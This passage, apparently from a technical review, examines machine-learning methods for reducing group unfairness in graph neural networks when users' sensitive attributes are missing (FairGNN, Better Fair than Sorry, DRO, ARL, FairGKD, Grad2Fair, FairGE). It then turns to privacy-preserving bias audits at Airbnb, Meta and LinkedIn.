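FairGLite's lead over FairAC is within the variation between runs. The paper criticises both older methods for ignoring that disadvantaged people may disclose less often, but its experiment hides attributes at random, so it cannot show whether FairGLite handles this better. The experiment also does not test FairAC on empty profiles, because it hides only the sensitive attribute.

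The paper also proves an upper limit on FairGLite's parity gap. The first part of this limit is the difference between the predictions for the two groups' average representations, and the second grows with the spread of individuals around those averages. Making the averages equal removes only the first part. Training can equalize them only for the estimated groups, so the real groups may still differ.

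Wang, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* that training the estimator and the classifier together may reduce the measured gap by changing the group labels instead of the predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women get a loan. If the estimator relabels 10 of the successful men as women, the rates become 33% and 27%. The measured gap falls from 20 points to 6, but the same people get loans as before.

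FairGNN's formula does little to prevent this among people who withhold their group, because L_E counts errors only among those who disclosed it. The paper's own method, FGLISA, trains the estimator first and freezes its labels before training the classifier to be fair. On Pokec-n, it reduced the parity gap from 8.4 to 1.6 points.

### Fair to the labels but not to the people

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can treat the estimated groups equally and still be unfair to the real ones. In the example of the vote among three friends, 40% of majority users and 25% of minority users saw the advertisement, a gap of 15 points. Because some users were mislabelled, including 70 of the 200 minority users, the measured gap was only 11.5 points.

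Suppose the platform closes that gap by showing the advertisement more often to everyone labelled as minority. The rate for the real minority rises only to about 32%, because the 70 mislabelled members get no benefit. The real gap is still about 8 points, just over half of the original 15.

FairGNN can do better than this because it removes information that distinguishes the groups, which may also help people with wrong labels. Dai and Wang proved that ideal training produces statistical parity between the real groups if the labels contain some information about those groups and if, among people of the same real group, wrong labels are unrelated to the classifier's representations.

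Under these conditions, even inaccurate labels are good enough. But the second condition is doubtful, because the estimator and the classifier use data from the same profiles and friends.

Lina and Silva's results show how much label accuracy mattered in practice. They compared FairGNN with RNF, another 2021 method, which generates its own group labels. RNF then blends the representations of people who have the same correct outcome but different group labels. The sensitive attribute was known for 30% of people, and parity gaps are given in points.

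| Graph | Gap without debiasing | RNF: correct labels | RNF: gap | FairGNN: correct labels | FairGNN: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8.3 | 59% | 4.2 | 70% | 5.7 |
| Credit | 12.1 | 73% | 5.3 | 90% | 5.6 |
| Bail | 19.1 | 53% | 8.5 | 56% | 7.9 |
| Basketball | 13.1 | 64% | 1.5 | 78% | 1.2 |
| Pokec-z | 12.1 | 65% | 5.5 | 81% | 5.2 |
| Pokec-n | 11.1 | 68% | 2.5 | 84% | 2.1 |

Every gap shrank, but more accurate labels did not always produce a smaller gap. On Bail, the labels were barely more accurate than chance, yet both methods reduced the gap by more than half. This counts against the objection, but the labels may not have caused the reduction, because a fairness penalty can narrow gaps simply by making a model's predictions more alike for everyone.

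Other results support the objection. In Wang and colleagues' tests of FairGLite, FairGNN lost more than nine points of accuracy on Credit without narrowing the gap, possibly because age is hard to estimate on that graph. Imputation there did no better than putting everyone in the larger group. Lina and Silva plotted FairGNN's representations on Bail and found that people of unknown race were concentrated in the region of unfavourable predictions.

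A platform could detect a failure like the one on Credit by keeping some users' disclosed attributes out of training, then measuring the real gap among those users. As with tests of imputation, the result may not apply to users who never disclose their attributes.

### Training against the worst case

Lina and Silva's method, Better Fair than Sorry, fills in missing attributes to make fairness as hard as possible to achieve. It trains three networks, each with a separate objective.

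| Network | Task | Training goal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Makes the main prediction | Minimise L_class + αL_bias |
| Bias network | Predicts the group from the classifier's representations | Maximise L_bias |
| Imputation network | Fills in missing attributes from profiles and ties | Minimise L_imp − βL_bias |

L_class is the error in the main prediction, and L_bias measures how well the bias network separates the groups. L_imp is the imputation network's error among people whose attribute is known. The imputation network therefore has to match the known attributes while choosing labels for everyone else that make the groups easier to separate. Combining the goals that involve L_bias gives

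min (classifier) max (imputation network, bias network): L_bias

In each round, the imputation network changes first, then the bias network and finally the classifier.

Suppose two ways of labelling the people with missing attributes fit the known data almost equally well, but one implies a gap of 5 points and the other a gap of 20. FairGNN's estimator would choose whichever fits slightly better, while Better Fair than Sorry favours the one with the 20-point gap.

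L_imp also sets a stricter requirement for small groups. The network has to score the correct group higher than the alternative by a margin proportional to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of people in the correct group. With 800 majority users and 200 minority users, the minority's margin is 41% larger. On the German graph, the remaining parity gap was 2.7 points with L_imp and 4.1 points with an ordinary error measure.

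### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems describe the method under ideal training. The first states that, for a given classifier, the imputation network finds the labels with the largest statistical parity gap. The second states that the classifier minimizes this gap, which reaches zero at the global optimum. If the real attributes are among the labels the imputation network could have chosen, the real gap cannot be larger than this largest gap, so it would be zero too.

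The proofs assume that both adversaries are optimal and that training finds the global optimum, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. They also do not account for errors in the main prediction and the imputation. Without the limit that L_imp imposes, the imputation network could put everyone with a favourable result in one group and everyone else in the other. Only a classifier that gives everyone the same result has no gap under every possible labelling.

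In practice, L_imp keeps the labels realistic, so the classifier can remain useful. But it also means the imputation network no longer searches only for the worst case, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. The theorems also do not cover the equal opportunity gap, although Lina and Silva suggest that a different L_bias could target other kinds of fairness.

Ordinary estimation can fail when the estimator puts everyone in one group or assigns groups at random, because the adversary then learns nothing that could guide the classifier towards fairness. Lina and Silva argue that their imputation network makes such assignments less likely because it searches for labels that separate people. In artificial networks with weak homophily, the other methods failed to learn even the main task.

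### What caution costs in accuracy

With 30% of attributes known, Better Fair than Sorry left smaller parity gaps than FairGNN on all six graphs. The difference was 3.0 points on German but only 0.2 on Pokec-n and 0.1 on the basketball graph. Its estimated attributes were also at least as accurate as FairGNN's, even though its method favours unfavourable estimates. On Pokec-n, they were right for 87% of people, compared with 84% for FairGNN.

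Lina and Silva measure the quality of predictions partly by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed favourable cases and false ones. Their method, Better Fair than Sorry, scored 2 points lower than a model that ignored fairness on both Pokec samples and the basketball graph, 3 points lower on Bail and Credit, and 4 points lower on German. FairGNN scored no better on any of the graphs, so in these tests preparing for the worst case lowered the F1 score no more than debiasing by estimation did.

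Assuming the worst case can do more harm when it is far from the truth. Lina and Silva acknowledge that their method may overestimate bias, as it did on Bail. The classifier then discards useful information to correct unfairness that does not exist. A lower β makes the imputation less pessimistic, which on Bail improved accuracy but widened the gap. β is hard to choose well when most attributes are missing, because the developer cannot see how large the real gap is. Lina and Silva chose it by the F1 score.

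### Training with no known attributes

Better Fair than Sorry can also run when nobody's sensitive attribute is known. The imputation network then uses the outcomes in the training data, such as good or bad credit, as the sensitive attribute. Lina and Silva reason that in the worst case, the sensitive group gets the worse outcomes. RNF was the only other method in their comparison that could run without any known sensitive attributes. The table shows parity gaps in points.

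| Graph | RNF, none known | Better Fair than Sorry, none known | Better Fair than Sorry, 30% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Credit | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Bail | 11.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Basketball | 6.5 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Pokec-z | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Pokec-n | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

On Pokec-n, Better Fair than Sorry had a smaller gap than RNF (4.29% compared with 7.58%) but also a lower F1 score (69.6% compared with 72.2%). Knowing 30% of the attributes reduced the gap on every graph, and by more than half on three of them. Even a partial survey of users can therefore help debias a model.

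The assumption about outcomes is hard to apply to Pokec, where the groups are regions and the outcome is a field of work, because no field is obviously worse than another. If the sensitive group actually has the better outcomes, the assumption does no harm, because swapping the names of the two groups leaves the gap between them unchanged. The assumption fails when outcomes in the training data are about equally good in both groups and the unfairness comes from the model.

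Suppose a minority makes up 20% of both qualified and unqualified users. A model shows a job advertisement to 40% of majority users and 25% of minority users, regardless of their qualifications. Then 37% of qualified users and 37% of unqualified users see it. If the imputation network uses qualifications to define the groups, the measured gap is zero, although the real gap is 15 points. The network is also trained to make bias look as large as possible, which could still lead it to identify the minority, but only if its output departs from the outcomes it was trained to match.

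The gaps narrow on Pokec even though the assumption makes little sense there, possibly because groups based on outcomes push the classifier to treat people with good and bad outcomes more alike. In the earlier example, half of group A and a quarter of group B were qualified, and the platform showed the advertisement to 70% of qualified users and 10% of unqualified ones. If training changed these rates to 55% and 25%, the parity gap would fall from 15 to 7.5 points without the model learning anything about who belongs to which group. However, fewer qualified people in both groups would see the advertisement.

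## Can a model be debiased without estimating anyone's attribute?

A platform can train a model to make fewer mistakes about the users it serves worst, or it can limit what the model learns from profiles and ties. Neither approach requires knowing anyone's group. In tests, such methods have often narrowed the gaps between real groups, but in at least one case the gap widened. A platform that doesn't know its users' attributes could not have noticed the change. The newest method for graphs, Grad2Fair, depends on a signal that separates the groups in an artificial graph of bank clients but not in a real social network.

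### Protecting whoever the model serves worst

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all users, so a small group has little influence on the model. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that this influence can shrink over time, because people who get poor results may stop using a service and the next version of the model then learns from even fewer of them.

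Their goal is to minimise the average error of the worst-served group. A developer who doesn't know the groups cannot calculate that error, but can put an upper limit on it with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO):

min (model) max (Q): E_Q[ℓ], where D(Q, P) ≤ r

Here ℓ is the model's error on a person, P is the real population, and Q is the population reweighted so that some people count more and others less. D measures how far Q is from P, as the average squared difference between a person's new weight and 1. If r is large enough, one of the permitted populations consists only of the smallest group, so that group's average error cannot exceed the maximum.

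The developer has to guess only how small the smallest group might be. If its share of users is α, Hashimoto and colleagues set r = (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group of 20%. Isolating that group takes a D of only 4, so setting r to 16 also lets the maximum concentrate on as few as the worst-served 6% of users.

The method ignores everyone whose error is below a threshold and squares the excess for everyone else. With a threshold of 0.5, a person with an error of 0.2 has no influence, and a person with an error of 1.0 has 25 times the influence of someone with an error of 0.6.

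Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on software that suggests the next word as people type. They had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, then used their feedback to simulate how the user base would develop. For the African-American tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English.

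A weakness of DRO is that a large error does not always mean a person belongs to a neglected group. The correct answer on record may simply be wrong, or someone may have planted false data. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, therefore raise the weights only where errors follow a pattern. Their method, ARL, trains two models against each other:

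min (learner) max (adversary): Σ λᵢ ℓᵢ, with λᵢ = 1 + n fᵢ / Σ f

The learner makes the predictions. The adversary takes each person's features and correct outcome, but not the error itself, and returns a number f between 0 and 1. It is trained to give high numbers to the kinds of people the learner gets wrong. If it gives one person 0.9 and three others 0.1 each, the first person's weight is 4 and the others' weights are 1.33 each.

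The adversary was a simple linear model, so it could hardly single out one mislabelled person among many similar ones. It could find a region of the data with many errors, such as low-income applicants who did repay their loans. If belonging to a minority is correlated with the features or the outcomes, such regions may contain many of that minority's members. Lahoti and colleagues thus use the same correlations that make proxies a problem elsewhere. On data about income, law school admission and reoffending, ARL ranked people in the worst-served protected group more accurately. It also improved the overall ranking on two of the three datasets. It did less well when many of the recorded outcomes were wrong.

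### Why the gap can remain

Improving results for the worst-served group is a different aim from making groups equal. Lahoti and colleagues state that their notion of fairness "permits inequalities".

| Model | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| First alternative | 97% | 75% | 22 points |
| Second alternative | 74% | 74% | None |

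The first alternative is better under the rule of protecting the worst-served group, because that group's accuracy is 75% rather than 74%. Many people would agree, since predictions become more accurate for both groups, although the gap between them widens.

A model can also be equally accurate for two groups and still give one of them the favourable result more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, half of group A and a quarter of group B were qualified for the advertised job. A model that showed the advertisement to exactly the qualified users would make no errors, so it would have no worst-served users to protect. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its statistical parity gap would be 25 points, compared with 15 for the original model.

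The people a model serves worst may not form a recognised demographic group. If a model makes most of its mistakes about people who have recently changed jobs, and such people are equally common in both demographic groups, correcting those mistakes does not change the gap between the groups. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that the supposedly least advantaged group may consist mainly of misclassified cases. Hashimoto and colleagues call their own method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the minorities it protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. They intended it for services such as speech recognition, where the benefit to the user is an accurate result.

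### Learning from teachers that see half the data

DRO and ARL treat people as separate records, whereas FairGKD, introduced in *The Devil is in the Data* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is designed for graphs. In the paper's tests on the German, Bail and basketball graphs, training a graph neural network on profiles alone or ties alone gave smaller parity gaps but lower accuracy than training it on the complete data.

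Their explanation is that a model picks up bias from its training data, so it cannot learn from homophily without ties or from proxies such as interests without profiles. However, Qian and colleagues found a smaller parity gap for basketball players when the model used ties.

FairGKD tries to keep the smaller gap without the loss of accuracy.

1. It trains one teacher on profiles alone and another on ties alone.
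2. A further network combines the teachers' representations of each user into one.
3. A student network learns from the complete data. Training rewards it both for correct predictions and for representations close to the combined one.

The second step is the weak point because, although each teacher lacks half of the data, the combined representation draws on both halves, including the proxies in the profiles and the homophily in the ties. The combined representation avoids only what a model would learn by using both halves together. Whether that is the main source of unfairness will vary by network.

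Zhu and colleagues reported that the method made predictions much fairer with little loss of accuracy. In a later paper, however, largely the same team described the fairness gains as marginal and as a by-product of removing bias in general.

### Grad2Fair: looking for groups among the mistakes

That later paper, *Grad2Fair* by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), looks for traces of the groups in a model's mistakes. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's error for a user would change if the numbers in that user's profile changed slightly. A long gradient means that small changes to the profile would change the error a lot.

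The team created seven artificial networks of 5,000 people, with increasing degrees of unfairness. Among people the model misclassified, the difference between the two groups' average gradients rose with the parity gap (correlation 0.93). Among correctly classified people, the groups' gradients overlapped.

The two real datasets the team examined this way gave opposite results. On German, whose graph is artificial, the gradients of misclassified men and women barely overlapped, so the signal was clear. On Pokec-z, a real social network, the gradients of misclassified users from the two regions overlapped completely, so there was no signal.

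#### GradDist

The same paper proposes GradDist, a measure of bias that needs no attributes. It draws a smooth curve of how often each gradient value occurs among misclassified people, finds the two highest peaks, g₁ and g₂, and divides the distance between them by the range of all the values:

GradDist = |g₁ − g₂| / (largest gradient − smallest gradient)

If the values run from 0 to 1 and the peaks are at 0.2 and 0.7, GradDist is 0.5. Each peak is meant to represent one group.

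GradDist correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias the researchers built into three families of artificial networks. They did not report such a test on real data, where two peaks could have many other causes. For example, one peak might consist of people wrongly refused a favourable result and the other of people wrongly given one. Where the groups' gradients overlap completely, as on Pokec-z, the peaks cannot represent the groups. GradDist also assumes exactly two groups, and it is not on the same scale as a parity gap, so a platform cannot infer from a value of 0.5 how many people it treats unfairly.

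#### Making the model worse, then better

Grad2Fair trains two models in succession and deliberately makes the first one biased. Neural networks tend to learn easy patterns first, and people who fit those patterns get confident predictions. After a short period of ordinary training, Grad2Fair therefore trains the first model only on the people with the most confident predictions (the top half in the experiments). This should make the model rely even more on the easy patterns and predict poorly for people who do not fit them.

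The second stage looks at everyone whom this biased model misclassifies. It measures the length of each person's gradient and rescales the lengths to k, which runs from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. It then trains a new model in which each person's error has the weight

w = 1 + λk for misclassified people, and w = 1 for everyone else

With λ = 10, the misclassified person with the longest gradient counts 11 times as much as someone the first model classified correctly. Grad2Fair therefore resembles DRO and ARL in giving more weight to people with bad predictions, and it uses the gradient to set each person's weight.

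The gradient can reflect things other than group membership, such as how many friends a user has. In a simple network that averages the data of a user and the user's friends, the user's own profile makes up half of the average for someone with one friend and a tenth for someone with nine. Other things being equal, the first user's gradient is five times as long. The weights may therefore favour users with few friends, which helps a minority only if its members have few friends.

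A theorem in the paper states that the second stage reduces the difference in average error between the disadvantaged group and everyone else. But the theorem assumes that members of the disadvantaged group get much larger weights and that training with these weights benefits them most. These are the main claims that need to be established, and the overlap on Pokec-z gives reason to doubt them.

#### Results

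The researchers compared methods on four graphs, but not on German, the graph with the clear signal. They used two kinds of graph neural network: GCN, which averages neighbours' data, and GIN, which sums it. The table shows parity gaps in points for four of the eight combinations of graph and network, with accuracy in brackets.

| Graph and network | No debiasing | FairGKD | Grad2Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
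| Credit, GCN | 11.9 (73.8%) | 11.8 (73.7%) | 4.7 (75.0%) |
| Credit, GIN | 11.3 (74.6%) | 10.6 (74.9%) | 4.9 (74.8%) |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 3.6 (68.3%) | 1.8 (68.0%) | 1.6 (66.7%) |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 2.8 (68.6%) | 2.7 (68.3%) | 0.9 (67.2%) |

Grad2Fair more than halved the gap in each case. The improvement on Credit was unstable. With GCN, the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, about as large as the remaining gap. On Pokec-z, Grad2Fair's lead over FairGKD was negligible.

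Leaving out the first stage made predictions fairer in most cases, and the figures for Credit and Pokec-n come from a version without it. On Pokec-z, the first stage increased the difference between the groups' average gradients but hardly changed the overall distributions.

The gap on Pokec-z may have shrunk because giving extra weight to mistakes changes who gets the favourable result, which can narrow a gap even if the weights are unrelated to the groups. The researchers tried removing each stage and extending the extra weight to all users, which did not reliably help. They did not report a version that gave every misclassified user the same extra weight, which would have shown whether the gradients mattered.

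### FairGE: zeros and eigenvectors

FairGE, Luo and colleagues' method, is meant for networks where some users have disclosed the sensitive attribute. It sets the attribute to zero for everyone else and keeps the disclosed values among the model's inputs. It represents the network by the leading eigenvectors of its adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of friends and a 0 for every other pair.

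Multiplying a column of numbers by this matrix gives each user the sum of their friends' numbers. An eigenvector is a column in which this multiplication scales every number by the same factor. The leading eigenvector, the one with the largest factor, gives high values to users who have many friends, especially if those friends are well connected too.

#### The reported improvement

Luo and colleagues report that FairGE narrows both fairness gaps by at least 16%, in relative terms, compared with the best existing methods. On the Credit dataset with half of the attributes missing, the parity gap was 0.48 points for FairGE and 0.59 for FairAC, which is 19% smaller but a difference of only about a tenth of a point.

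FairGE's lead also disappears or narrows in some tests. With 20% of sensitive attributes missing on Credit, FairAC had the smaller parity gap, at 0.09 points against FairGE's 0.24. On AMiner-S, a network of researchers, FairGE's lead in statistical parity was about 1% or less at two of the six missing rates.

Another reason for caution about the tiny gaps on Credit is that FairGE may have made nearly the same prediction for everyone. About 78% of the clients in those data did not default, so a model that always predicts "no default" is about 78% accurate and has no gap. FairGE's accuracy there was between 77.1% and 78.2%.

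The experiments only include values missing completely at random, so they do not cover users who withhold an attribute because of its value.

#### What does the third theorem prove?

Luo and colleagues' third theorem is supposed to show that zeros "effectively recover" the sensitive attributes of a user's wider circle. Let h be the column of true attributes, h₀ the same column with zeros for the missing values, and A the adjacency matrix. The theorem compares directions, using the cosine of the angle between two columns:

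lim cos(Aᵏh₀, h) = lim cos(Aᵏh, h) as k → ∞

The equation holds under ordinary conditions, but it is not specific to zeros. Repeated multiplication by A turns almost any starting column towards the leading eigenvector, so both sides of the equation have the same limit, the cosine between that eigenvector and h.

For example, suppose a network has four people. Anna, Ben and Clara are all friends with one another, and David is friends only with Clara. Anna and Ben belong to the group coded 1.

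| Starting column (Anna, Ben, Clara, David) | Shares of the total after many multiplications |
|---|---|
| True groups: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 27.0%, 27.0%, 31.5%, 14.5% |
| Ben's group replaced by zero: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 27.0%, 27.0%, 31.5%, 14.5% |
| Ones for everybody: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 27.0%, 27.0%, 31.5%, 14.5% |
| Every group wrong: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 27.0%, 27.0%, 31.5%, 14.5% |

The limit depends on who is friends with whom, not on anyone's attribute. In the published proof, the only term that depends on the zeros used to fill the blanks appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The theorem would therefore still hold if the platform had filled the blanks with ones, or with random zeros and ones.

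Real models use only a few multiplications, so the choice of filling can matter. The paper argues that the result still holds after two or three steps because the largest factor far exceeds the others. But to the extent that this is true, the attributes have already dropped out by then.

The eigenvectors can also carry group information. In a network of two equally large groups with most ties inside each group, the leading eigenvector has roughly the same value for everyone, but the second typically has positive values in one group and negative values in the other. A model that receives both eigenvectors can separate the groups without using anyone's attribute.

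#### Zero is also a group

FairGE codes the two groups as 0 and 1, so a zero for a missing attribute looks the same as membership of the group coded 0. If group A is coded 1 and half of the 1,000 users in the earlier example disclose their group, the column contains 300 ones and 700 zeros, and the zeros represent all 400 members of B and 300 members of A. If the platform swapped the codes, there would be 200 ones, and the 800 zeros would represent all 600 members of A and 200 of B.

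FairGE therefore does not try to infer missing attributes, but it still treats everyone who did not disclose theirs as a member of whichever group is coded 0. A platform could avoid this by coding the groups −1 and 1, or by adding a column that records whether the attribute is known.

Experiments on a Facebook graph of 1,045 people give some support to filling in missing values with zeros. With 10% of values missing, the parity gap was 0.9 percentage points with zeros, 1.0 with the average and 1.7 with ones. These differences are small for a test set of about 260 people, where one person's result would change a group's rate by 0.8 points if the two groups were equally large. With 40% missing, ones gave a smaller equal opportunity gap than zeros.

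### Success is measurable only with the attributes

The experiments on all five methods used group labels to evaluate the results. Lahoti and colleagues removed the protected features from training and testing but used them to compute accuracy for each group. Hashimoto and colleagues sorted the tweets in their dataset by estimated demographic group. The experiments on FairGKD, Grad2Fair and FairGE used the true attributes to calculate parity and equal opportunity gaps. This is the right way to test a method, but a platform without these attributes cannot repeat the test on its own users.

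A platform without attributes cannot safely rely on the published results either. On Pokec-n, the parity gap before any debiasing was 11.1 points in Lina and Silva's experiments, and 2.8 or 0.8 points in the Grad2Fair experiments, depending on the network. For the network with the 0.8-point gap, FairGKD increased the gap to 2.3 points. Such a platform would have seen only a half-point fall in accuracy, and might have accepted it in the belief that the model had become fairer.

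Sensitive attributes can also influence a method's design. Whether to use Grad2Fair's first stage depends on the graph. The researchers left it out for Credit and Pokec-n after an experiment that measured fairness with true attributes. A platform without those attributes would have to make the same decision without knowing which version is fairer.

Such a check can require a large sample. If about half of each group gets the favourable result, measuring a gap to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes roughly 19,000 randomly chosen people from each group. A smaller sample could detect a 10-point gap but could not confirm that a method had reduced a gap from 2.8 points to 0.9. A platform that obtains attributes for thousands of users could also train on some of that data, which removes much of the reason for choosing a method that needs no attributes.

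### Is a revealing gradient an inference?

The Grad2Fair paper presents its method as a way to avoid predicting demographics. But it also states that gradients can in some cases allow "accurate inference of demographic labels" and describes them as a proxy for identifying hidden minority groups. If a user's gradient reveals their ethnicity, the weight calculated from it also reveals it, at least in part. The weights could then be special category data under the Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9 GDPR.

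This differs from ordinary imputation because nobody assigns a label, the weights are needed only during training, and nobody can tell which group a long gradient indicates without knowing some users' attributes. A long gradient may also mean only that the user has few friends. These points reduce the risk to users, but they do not settle whether the weights are special category data. ARL raises the same issue because its weights clustered around two values, 1 and 4, which is close to sorting people into two groups.

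Grad2Fair's privacy advantage is also weakest where the method is most likely to improve fairness. On data like German, the gradients separate the groups, which helps Grad2Fair reduce bias but makes its weights similar to an inferred attribute. On data like Pokec-z, the weights reveal little about anyone's group, but there is also less reason to expect them to help the disadvantaged one. A platform with no known attributes cannot tell which case applies to its network. If it uses the method against ethnic bias, the cautious course is to treat the weights as special category data and delete them after training.

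## Can an audit be done without the platform holding the attributes?

An auditor can measure a gap between groups without telling the platform anyone's ethnicity. Either another party must hold the attributes or several parties must hold encrypted pieces of them, so that the platform receives only totals. Airbnb, LinkedIn and Meta all use such arrangements to measure racial gaps in the United States, but LinkedIn and Meta depend heavily on American census tables. In the EU, the most workable options are to have an independent body survey users with their explicit consent or to use totals from a national statistics office.

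| Arrangement | Who holds the attributes | What the platform hands over | What an auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party | Accounts and their results | Any gap between the groups on file |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody in readable form, or one party briefly | Encrypted results | Sums and averages for each group |
| Voluntary survey | Whoever runs the survey | Results for those who answered | The gap among those who answered |
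| Data donation | The auditor | Copies of their own data, to users | What the donors saw |
| Statistics office | The office | A list of people and their results | Gaps between groups in official registers |

### A third party that holds the attributes

*Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposed ways to reduce discrimination without companies collecting sensitive data. In one, summarised in Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, a trusted third party stores the data needed to discover discrimination and build fairness constraints into a model.

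In the example of 1,000 users, the platform would send the third party a list of accounts and say which of them saw the job advertisement. The third party would look up each person's group and return four numbers, showing that 240 of 600 users in group A and 100 of 400 in group B saw the advertisement. The platform could then calculate the exact gap of 15 percentage points. However, the third party would learn both who belongs to which group and who saw the advertisement, and a leak from it could expose both.

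In 2023, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) took up the problem that many service providers struggle to get the data they need to test for bias. CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* explores new ways around this difficulty. *Demographic Data Survey Full Report* describes two experiments with 4,046 UK adults on the main alternatives to a company asking its users directly. One tested attitudes to third parties collecting the data for companies, and the other tested attitudes to companies predicting the attributes from data they already have.

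Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, is a working example that involves outside partners. It measures perceived race, the race others would assume a guest to be, because Airbnb wants to know whether hosts treat guests differently. According to Osoba and colleagues, a third party estimates the attribute and an external facilitator helps with the computation. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) adds that data flow in only one direction between the parties.

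Airbnb also anonymises the records. Under k-anonymity, each record must match at least k − 1 others in every column that could identify someone. A further rule, p-sensitivity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. Otherwise, anyone who knew that a guest was in a set would also know the guest's perceived race. Bloomston and colleagues illustrate k-anonymity with five users and k = 2:

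| User | Accepted and rejected requests | After anonymisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 5 | 11 and 1 | Removed |

The share of accepted requests falls from 17 of 23 (74%) to 6 of 11 (55%), mainly because the most active user matches no other user. Far fewer people are unique in a large dataset, but unusual users are still the most likely to disappear. If unusual users are more common in one group, the measured gap changes. Airbnb checks how much anonymisation has altered the data by comparing the columns before and after, for example by their correlation. It has to do this without data on race, so the check can't directly show how much the gap between groups has changed.

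### Computing on encrypted answers

Encryption can remove the need to trust a single third party with everything. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues developed methods for working with encrypted sensitive attributes. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes this work, explains that a company can train a fair model, or a regulator can check one, without users revealing their attributes or the company disclosing its model.

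One technique is secret sharing. Suppose a survey firm codes members of group B as 1 and members of A as 0, then splits each code into three numbers whose sum leaves that code as the remainder after division by 100. It might split a 1 into 37, 85 and 79, which add up to 201, and a 0 into 12, 40 and 48, which add up to 100. Three universities each receive one number per person, and none can work out anyone's group from its own numbers. Each university then adds up its numbers, giving totals of 49, 125 and 127. These add up to 301, which leaves a remainder of 1, so one of the two people belongs to B.

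In July 2022, Meta announced a survey of this type for American Instagram users. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes an in-app notice inviting people to state their race or ethnicity on an outside website. Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, names the polling company YouGov as the survey's administrator.

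| Party | What it holds |
|---|---|
| YouGov | Answers filed under random numbers, deleted within 30 days of upload |
| Meta | The account behind each random number, and the results to be audited |
| Northeastern, Texas Southern and Central Florida universities | One share of each answer, under the random number |

To run an audit, Meta encrypts a result for each respondent, such as a model's score, and sends it to the universities labelled with the respondent's random number. The universities combine the results with their shares, add random noise and return an encrypted sum for each group. Without the noise, Meta could compare two sums that differ by one person and learn that person's answer.

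The design prevents any one party from linking an account to an answer. But until YouGov deletes the raw answers, it and Meta could make that link together, so the guarantee depends on the two companies keeping their data apart as well as on the mathematics.

### LinkedIn's two teams

LinkedIn applies encryption inside a single company. The responsible AI team has the data on race, the product team has the results of the system under test, and neither sees the other's data. Osoba and colleagues describe the steps:

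1. The responsible AI team estimates each US member's probability of belonging to six racial or ethnic groups from surname and postcode, using BISG. It adds the survey answers of the 6% who gave them, after randomly changing about one answer in 20.
2. Both teams encrypt their member numbers with both teams' keys. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member gets the same code in both tables. The teams match the records and delete the codes.
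3. The product team encrypts its results in a way that allows addition and multiplication without decryption. The responsible AI team weights them by the probabilities and adds them up.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of belonging to group B, and the first and third saw a job advertisement. The weighted number of viewers is 1.0 out of 1.2, or 83%. To hide even these two numbers from the product team, the responsible AI team multiplies both by the same random number, say 7. The product team decrypts 7.0 and 8.4, whose ratio is still 83%.

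The company as a whole still has the surnames, postcodes and survey answers, but it does not keep a table of estimated ethnicity, because the system deletes the estimates after each test. Badrinarayanan and colleagues also list a right for members to opt out.

Osoba and colleagues found no sign that a system that ranks members placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too high or too low in the top six positions. They also found that, in a system that recommends items, the quality of the ranking did not differ significantly between the six groups.

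Both results are weaker than they seem. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, a test that can miss statistically significant gaps. For example, if separate samples of two groups had rates of 40% and 45%, each accurate to within 3 points, the intervals would overlap. But the margin of error for the difference would be only about 4.2 points, so the 5-point gap would be statistically significant. The intervals also do not account for errors in estimating race, and members whose race is hard to estimate pull the measured gap towards zero.

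In the second test, every group also scored below 80% of the average for the whole test dataset, so the members tested were not typical. Osoba and colleagues think this is most likely because they had to exclude people outside the United States and residents of some states with their own privacy laws.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System goes beyond measurement and changes who sees an advertisement. It resulted from a US government lawsuit accusing the company of discrimination in housing advertisements. The parties settled in June 2022, with a civil penalty of $115,054 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*).

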